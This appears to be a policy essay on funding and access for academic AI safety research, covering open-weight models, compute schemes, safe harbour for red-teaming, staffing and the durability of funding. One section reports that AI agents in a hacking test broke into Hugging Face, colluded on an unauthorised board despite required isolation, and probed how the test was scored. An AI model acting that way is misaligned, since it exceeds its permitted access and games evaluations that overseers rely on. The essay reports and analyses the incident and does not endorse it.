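Open-weight models are the best alternative to a company's own systems, because researchers can look inside them and retrain them. The common objection is that they are out of date, so findings about them may not apply to the models people use.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If a university team picks the best open-weight model available and publishes a year later, its results describe a system about 16 months behind the frontier. Twelve of those months come from doing and publishing the research, and the team would face the same delay with the best closed model. An engineer who shortened the project by four months would make up for the disadvantage of using an open model.

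But the four-month estimate compares general ability, not safety. An open-weight model could equal a closed one at mathematics and still be worse at noticing when it is being tested, or better at hiding its intentions. Companies also have unreleased models that are more capable than any on sale. And commercial chatbots come with filters and monitoring that aren't part of the model's weights, so studying an open-weight model can't show whether those work.

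The other problem is the size of the models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Eight chips with 96 gigabytes of memory each hold only 768 gigabytes, so an academic with eight of them can't load the model. The weights are free, but using them requires public computing or a budget for the cloud.

Smaller models are sometimes a better choice. Togelius and Yannakakis point out that they are much easier to analyse, and that a simple problem can be enough to prove a new method's worth. They also warn that language is hard to scale down beyond a certain point. A team could look for a fault in a small model first, then use its public computing time to check whether the finding holds in a few large ones. If the effect gets steadily stronger or weaker with size, the trend gives some idea of what to expect in a frontier model, though it would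 not predict an ability that appears suddenly.

### Access that companies offer

Academics can test closed models through ordinary paid accounts, and some companies give researchers free credits. Dahan and colleagues list Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that provide models through NAIRR. This access is useful for studying how a chatbot behaves, but it doesn't include the model's weights, and a company can stop offering credits. The cloud services of Amazon, Google and Nvidia were "on pause" in the January 2026 list.

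NAIRR also has to protect applicants from the companies that contribute resources to it. The committee that matches projects to computers includes representatives of every provider, so a company could learn that a professor plans to test its model. Applicants who want only government-funded computers can ask NAIRR to hide their proposals from the companies, but researchers who need a company's own model can't hide their plans from that company as easily.

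Researchers also risk losing their accounts. A company's terms of use may forbid attempts to get past a model's safeguards, which is what a red team does. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith or suspend their accounts. Suspension is probably the greater worry for a university team, since it could abruptly end a two-year project.

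Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing or closing a researcher's account, and it may not cover a study of whether a chatbot gives racist advice. A law could go further, but it would need to define good faith carefully, because a criminal caught attacking a model could claim to be a researcher. Sensible conditions would include reporting serious flaws to the developer first and leaving other users' data alone. Universities are well placed to meet these conditions because they have ethics committees and can vouch for their staff.

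Legal protection makes it safer for researchers to use the access they already have, but it doesn't give them any new information about a model. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could see how a model changes during training and read incident reports, the two kinds of information that outsiders find hardest to get.

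The evaluators' value to open research will depend on the terms they work under. If the company chooses them, pays them and approves what they publish, they will have much better access than university researchers but much less independence. A PhD student needs papers and can't risk spending a year on work that might stay confidential. A staff scientist with a secure job could do this work, and the university could send someone else to the company when she returned.

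### Who investigated the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking abilities. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other. METR reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

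The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published their findings on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. No university published an outside investigation alongside theirs.

Universities lacked the data, which belonged to OpenAI. A company in the middle of a crisis will presumably turn to people it already knows, and METR had tested OpenAI's models before. A shortage of chips is unlikely to have held universities back, because reading 70,000 messages takes far less computing than training a model. The best universities also have plenty of people who understand AI agents and computer security.

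Speed probably mattered too. The whole investigation took less time than NAIRR allows for answering an application. A nonprofit can ask several engineers to work on nothing else for a month, but a professor has lectures to prepare and students with their own theses to finish. The university's lawyers may also need weeks to agree on confidentiality terms.

These explanations suggest different remedies. If relationships with companies matter most, more grants won't help much, but a law giving accredited universities a right to incident records might. If the problem is staff, a university could keep a small team of engineers and staff scientists whose jobs let them switch to an investigation at short notice, with confidentiality terms agreed in advance. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it considered asking a university, so it is hard to say which remedy would help more.

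### The staff who make access useful

A university AI safety group needs both chips and money for staff. UKRI's British scheme provides only chips, while the American scheme gives NSF's hubs money for staff but no chips. A group usually has to get the two from different funders on different dates.

NSF's hub money can pay for system administrators, software engineers, security specialists and people who train users. The priority is "AI for science facilitators", who work closely with researchers to get projects running. At the hypothetical American cost of $150,000 a year plus 50% overhead, a $12 million award would pay for about ten people for five years, and a $4 million award for three or four. The real numbers will be lower because the award must also cover teacher training and the running of the hub. These staff would serve researchers in every science across a state, so a safety group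 could expect occasional help rather than its own engineer.

Canada already spreads its support staff around the country. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which coordinates the national systems, has more than 230 support staff at universities and research institutes for 26,000 researchers, or about one for every 113.

Different kinds of access require different skills. To use a large computing allocation well, a group needs an engineer who can split a model across many chips. If a badly configured job runs at half speed, it uses 10,000 GPU hours to do what should take 5,000. Research on model weights and internals requires someone to keep the interpretability tools working as new models come out. Research on incident records requires data managers who can store confidential logs securely and build tools to search them.

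Togelius and Yannakakis give one more reason why students rarely fill these roles. A large AI project needs many people to work together for months or years, but only one of them can be first author of the paper.

Under UKRI's rules, a research software engineer can lead a Gateway project on the same terms as an academic. The open access call required university project leaders to be lecturers or equivalent, so many engineers could apply for Gateway's small allocations but not for the large ones in the open access call.

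Timing causes more trouble than eligibility. Once UKRI awards a Gateway project, the team can't defer the start and has three months to use its computing hours. Hiring an engineer may take about twice that long, so a team that waits for the award before recruiting may lose its hours before anyone arrives. If it recruits first, it may end up paying an engineer who has no computing time.

A funder could avoid this by including some time from a central pool of engineers with each allocation. Six weeks of an engineer's time would cost about £12,400 at the break-even rate of £413 a day. A full Gateway allocation would cost £20,000 at £2 per GPU hour, so the help would be worth its cost if a group would otherwise have wasted about 60% of its hours. A new group with no engineer might well waste that much, but an experienced one probably wouldn't, so UKRI could offer the help only to first-time users,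 who already get priority for the chips.

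## Whether public funding lasts

A university can rent more computing power within days, but building a team that uses it well takes years, and that team can break up within months if the money stops. Public funding for American science has stopped or slowed several times, and the damage to researchers was often out of proportion to the sums involved.

### The NIH budget doubles, then stalls

Between 1998 and 2003, Congress nearly doubled the NIH budget, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. Adjusted for the prices researchers paid, this was an increase of 66%. Growth slowed to 3% in 2004 and stopped by 2007, when the budget bought almost 11% less research than in 2004. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, tracked applications for NIH's standard research grants and their equivalents.

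| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-time applicants: applications | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| First-time applicants: awards | 1,545 | 1,720 | 1,384 |
| First-time applicants: success rate | 22.7% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Previously funded applicants: applications | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Previously funded applicants: awards | 4,782 | 5,730 | 4,677 |
| Previously funded applicants: success rate | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

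NIH made fewer of these awards in 2006 than in 1998, although its budget was almost twice as large. Part of the reason is that the average award for a new project grew from about $217,000 in 1997 to $360,000 in 2006. NIH also had to keep paying for the grants it had made in earlier years.

Applications kept rising after funding stopped growing. Freeman and Van Reenen attribute this to professors who need one grant to keep a laboratory open and send in a second proposal when the odds get worse. In 2003, 17% of proposals for new projects succeeded on the first attempt, but by 2006 only 8% did. Revising and resubmitting a proposal could delay a project by perhaps a year, and someone had to pay the staff in the meantime.

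Laboratories had expanded largely by hiring postdocs, whose numbers in biology grew by 18% during the doubling. Freeman and Van Reenen thought that no more than 20% to 30% of this larger group of postdocs could expect an academic research position, compared with about three-quarters in the 1970s. NIH's own laboratories lost 9% of their lead researchers. The average age of scientists winning their first standard grant had risen from 35.2 in 1970 to 42.9 by 2005. The doubling didn't cause this long-term rise, but NIH didn't use the extra money to reverse it.

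Freeman and Van Reenen wrote in *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Issues in Science and Technology) that the doubling "did not appear to produce a dramatic outpouring of high-quality research". Biomedical publications from American laboratories kept growing at about the same steady rate. They might have grown more slowly without the extra money, so this is weak evidence that the doubling achieved little. There is much better evidence that it disrupted careers.

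### Why a flat budget can wreck careers

Freeman and Van Reenen borrow a model from the economics of factory investment. The number of researchers this year, K, equals new recruits, I, plus everyone who stayed on from last year:

Kₜ = Iₜ + (1 − δ)Kₜ₋₁

Here δ is the share who leave each year. In a field of constant size, recruits only replace the people who leave.

Suppose a country has 1,000 AI safety researchers, 5% of them leave each year, and the government wants 1,500. To reach that number in two years, the field has to recruit 300 people in the first year and about 313 in the second. After that, it needs only 75 a year to replace those who leave. A student who started a PhD during the expansion would graduate into a job market with about a quarter as many openings, even if the budget had not been cut. If the expansion took ten years instead, recruitment would never exceed 123 a year,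 so the later drop to 75 would be much smaller.

Rapid growth is also more expensive, because opening five laboratories at once is probably more than five times as disruptive as opening one. If the cost of disruption rises with the square of the number of posts added in a year, that cost is five times as high for adding 250 posts a year over two years as for adding 50 a year over ten.

The model leaves out the possibility that a dangerous AI system may be in use within ten years, and safety research that arrives after that would be worth much less. If a government needs to expand the field quickly, it could hire experienced engineers from other fields on well-paid five-year contracts instead of training a large cohort of students. When the contracts end, the engineers could return to their old careers more easily than new PhDs could start theirs.

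### Gun research after 1996

In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, from using its money to "advocate or promote gun control". This rule, called the Dickey Amendment, didn't forbid research. But Congress also cut the CDC's budget by exactly the amount the agency had been spending on firearm injuries, according to *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research*, and the agency behaved as if the research were banned. By 2011 Congress had extended similar wording to NIH.

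Publications on gun violence began a decade-long fall in the late 1990s or early 2000s, according to *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018*. The fall happened in medicine, the life sciences and the social sciences. Publications started to rise again apparently around 2010, well before the health agencies resumed substantial funding, so federal money can't fully explain the rise.

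After the Sandy Hook school shooting, President Obama told the CDC and NIH in January 2013 that they could fund research on the causes of gun violence. Little changed at first. *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* counted only three NIH studies explicitly about firearm injuries after the president's instruction. Large sums came only after Congress agreed that the Dickey Amendment allowed research. The CDC and NIH awarded more than $150 million between 2020 and 2022, or about $50 million a year, according to *Information Needs and Data Harmonization*.

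By then the gap in funding had done lasting damage. *Information Needs and Data Harmonization* repeats a description of American firearm data as "disordered and highly segmented" and useful only for narrow studies. University of Michigan researchers set up a consortium in 2019 that became the basis for a shared archive. A scientist who finished a doctorate at 28 in 1996 would have been 52 when the new money arrived. Congress could restore the budget in a single vote, but nobody could go back to collect the records or train the researchers missing from the previous 24 years.

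The National Institute of Justice, which funds research on crime, kept funding gun research throughout and awarded nearly $2 million in 2014, according to *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research*. But criminal justice research mostly concerns deterrence and investigations, while public health research looks more at the social conditions that lead to violence. Having a second funder kept some gun research going, and that funder's interests helped determine which research continued.

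### American AI funding since 2025

In 2025, NSF terminated some grants before their end dates, and its budget has been in dispute since. Early termination is worse for support staff than ordinary expiry because they can't plan for it. If a funder ended the first section's hypothetical four-year grant after two years, it would save about $900,000. But the engineer would have had only 18 months of work instead of 42, and the project would end just as other universities were about to start using the software.

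In an article on the University of Chicago's website, the computer scientists Rebecca Willett and Henry Hoffmann opposed proposals for large cuts to NSF, NIH and other agencies. They put all federal research spending on AI at well under $4 billion a year. They were defending their own field's funding, and their list of technologies that grew out of public grants leaves out the grants that led nowhere. Their best example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. It depended on the Protein Data Bank, a public collection that people had to maintain for decades before anyone could use it this way.

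NSF invests over $700 million a year in AI, according to NSF's *Super Intelligence*. On 8 October 2026, NSF announced further programmes, including support for students and early-career researchers, in addition to $1.5 billion of investments announced in August. AI as a whole is therefore still a priority, but that doesn't secure funding for safety research. The first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which NSF has since archived, came to $10.9 million, or about 1.6% of $700 million. NSF could close a programme of that size without visibly changing its total for AI. A government that promises lasting support for AI safety research should therefore publish a separate figure for it every year.

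### What longer support did for biologists

A standard NIH grant usually lasts three to five years and pays for a particular project. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, typically appoints a biologist for five years, lets them change direction and encourages them to take risks. Its first review is lenient. Anyone it drops gets two more years of money while they look for another funder.

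Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 biologists whom the charity appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes. The prizes were small, so the winners still needed NIH grants. (Azoulay and colleagues published the final version in a journal in 2011.)

The charity had chosen exceptional people, so a simple comparison would have been unfair. Azoulay and colleagues used each scientist's earlier papers, NIH funding, field and other characteristics to estimate how likely the charity was to appoint them. They dropped 49 people who had no good match in the other group, and gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the charity's choices. Then they compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

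The appointments raised the number of papers by an estimated 39%. The effect was larger for influential work, with 55% more papers among the most cited 5% in the life sciences and 97% more among the top 1%. The charity's scientists also failed more often, publishing about a third more papers that did worse than their least successful earlier work. Their papers used newer keywords and overlapped less with their previous research, as we would expect if they were trying riskier ideas.

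Selection is still a problem. Before appointment, the charity's scientists had already published an average of 8.5 papers in the top 1%, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners. Weighting can correct for differences that appear in the records, but not for a committee's ability to recognise a biologist who is about to do something new. The extra failures make it less likely that the charity just picked scientists who would have excelled anyway. But a committee that was good at finding risk-takers would produce the same pattern.

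The charity also gives its scientists a lot of money, and per dollar they published no more papers than researchers funded by NIH. So a government that lengthened its grants without spending more shouldn't expect 39% more papers, though it might get more ambitious ones.

The two groups' output didn't diverge until four or five years after the appointments. An Alignment Project grant of the recommended length lasts at most two years, so it would expire before anyone could see a similar effect.

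Azoulay and colleagues begin with Mario Capecchi, a biologist who asked NIH in 1980 to fund three projects. Reviewers advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammals. He spent most of the grant on it anyway, and shared a Nobel prize in 2007 for the knock-out mice that resulted. NIH's money did pay for the discovery, though the story is usually told as one about timid reviewers. Capecchi was willing to risk losing his funding if the project failed, but a professor whose grant also pays two engineers with families might reasonably have taken the advice.

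The study followed the heads of laboratories, so it doesn't measure how job security affects engineers or staff scientists. NSF's new Office of Metascience would be a good place to test this, because it will run experiments on how agencies fund science and publish the results.

Longer or larger grants also mean fewer winners unless the budget grows. NSF raised its average award by 72% between 1997 and 2006, partly so that scientists would spend less time writing proposals. The number of awards rose by only 13%, while proposals rose by 58% and the success rate fell from 30% to 21%. More of the eventual winners had to submit three or more proposals, so the policy probably increased the time scientists spent writing them.

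### Safety, security and "super intelligence"

A programme that needs political approval every year has good reason to use the words its government likes. Britain's AI Security Institute began as the AI Safety Institute. President Trump ordered US agencies on 29 September 2026 to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" on their websites and in their reports and policy documents, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. GovSignals' website for AI Forge now lists CAISI as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

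The best argument for going along with such changes is that they protect budgets. A politician who thinks "AI safety" is an excuse for regulation may still fund work to stop a hostile country from sabotaging an AI system. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, rejects "overly burdensome regulation" but acknowledges that advanced AI raises new national security considerations.

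AI Forge fits this argument well. Its slogan is about national security, but it funds research on interpretability and control, which many safety researchers would want to study anyway. Its second set of challenges includes keeping control of AI systems that do research and development on their own, which is one of the biggest worries about advanced AI. A programme with "safety" in its name might not have lasted long enough to fund that work.

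The opposing view is that a security agency will mainly fund research on security. AI Forge's challenge on attacks is about whether the government can "preserve mission capability as adversaries adapt". Studies of emotional dependence on chatbots or biased hiring software seem unlikely to fit. In Britain, the institute's first grants covered AI risks in the workplace, but its later Challenge Fund was for work on AI security. Researchers who study harm from the government's own use of AI may have the most trouble getting funded, because the agency funding the work is also the customer.

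Gun research supports both views. The National Institute of Justice could keep funding it because the institute treated guns as a crime problem, and the field lost much of its public health research for the same reason. The practical answer is for security agencies to fund the work they care about and for a research council to fund the rest. That works only if the council doesn't cut its own programme on the grounds that the security agencies already fund enough AI safety research.

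The American change of name also creates smaller problems. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that surpasses people at everything, as Business Today notes in *'AI is like fake news'*. Under the order, the term covers everything American law already calls AI, which would include an ordinary film recommendation system. A professor who proposes to study the risks of superintelligence will have to explain which meaning she intends. Agencies don't have to revise existing grants, so anyone adding up spending by keyword will need to search for both the old and new terms.

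The order doesn't change what NSF may fund, but the president's science adviser has 60 days to propose a new legal definition that could affect which projects qualify.

### Ways to make funding last

Some safeguards make a sudden stop to research less likely or give staff time to adjust, but none can fully protect the research from a government determined to stop it.

| Device | What it protects against | How it can fail |
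|---|---|---|
| Endowment | Annual budget decisions | Investments lose value, or the research becomes outdated |
| Levy on companies | Competition with hospitals and schools for tax money | Legislators repeal it or spend it on something else |
| Multi-year commitment | Uncertainty from one year to the next | A new government cancels it, or everything ends on the same date |
| Stabilisation fund | Gaps between grants | It runs out if the cut is permanent |
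| Shared international fund | One country's change of mind | Several countries lose interest together |

An endowment is the most secure form of funding but needs by far the most money at the start. The £27 million that would support seven senior engineers indefinitely would pay for 35 to 39 over five years. A government that expects the next five years to matter most should prefer the larger team. An endowment makes more sense for work that needs to continue for decades, such as maintaining a public archive of AI failures.

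A levy, like the one that pays for American tobacco research, needs much less money up front. It should raise a predictable amount if the law fixes the total in advance. If the levy were instead a percentage of AI companies' revenue, the research budget would rise and fall with the industry, and a crash could cause the same trouble as the end of the NIH doubling.

A multi-year commitment is easier to arrange, but its end date is a problem, as with the five-year plan that doubled the NIH budget. A rolling commitment would help. The government would confirm the fifth year's budget during the first year, and so on each year, so staff would know about any cut several years ahead unless ministers broke the promise.

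The Howard Hughes charity's two-year wind-down for scientists it drops is also worth copying. The charity dropped 15.5% of its scientists at the first review. If a British funder dropped the same share of its engineers after five years and paid them for two more, the wind-down would cost about £22,600 per engineer hired, adding 6% to five years' pay and on-costs. That is cheap for a promise that would stop engineers from leaving in the fourth year in case they are dropped.

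Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding a "stabilization" payment to each grant, which the university would have to save for periods when funding levels off. A university with £10 million of grants a year and a 5% payment would have £2.5 million after five years, enough to cover 34 engineers' pay and on-costs for a year. They also propose a fund for basic science, financed by diverting some of the tax credits that companies get for research. They admit that nobody has the evidence to predict how well either idea would work. The university would need to keep its reserve in a separate account, or a dean might spend it on something else, such as building repairs.

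A fund supported by several governments is less likely to lose all its money than a fund supported by one, but more likely to lose part of it. Suppose each government has a 10% chance of pulling out in any year. A fund that depends on one government has a 41% chance of losing that government's support within five years. If three governments pay equal shares and decide independently, there is a 7% chance that all three leave in that time and a 79% chance that at least one does. A shared fund should therefore keep enough in reserve to replace one member's share for a year or two.

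Governments' funding decisions are linked because governments watch each other and face the same recessions. Partners in a joint fund may also rely on one country to run it. The Alignment Project had public money from three countries, yet its second round didn't open as planned. Partners could agree at the start on who will run the competition if the lead country stops.
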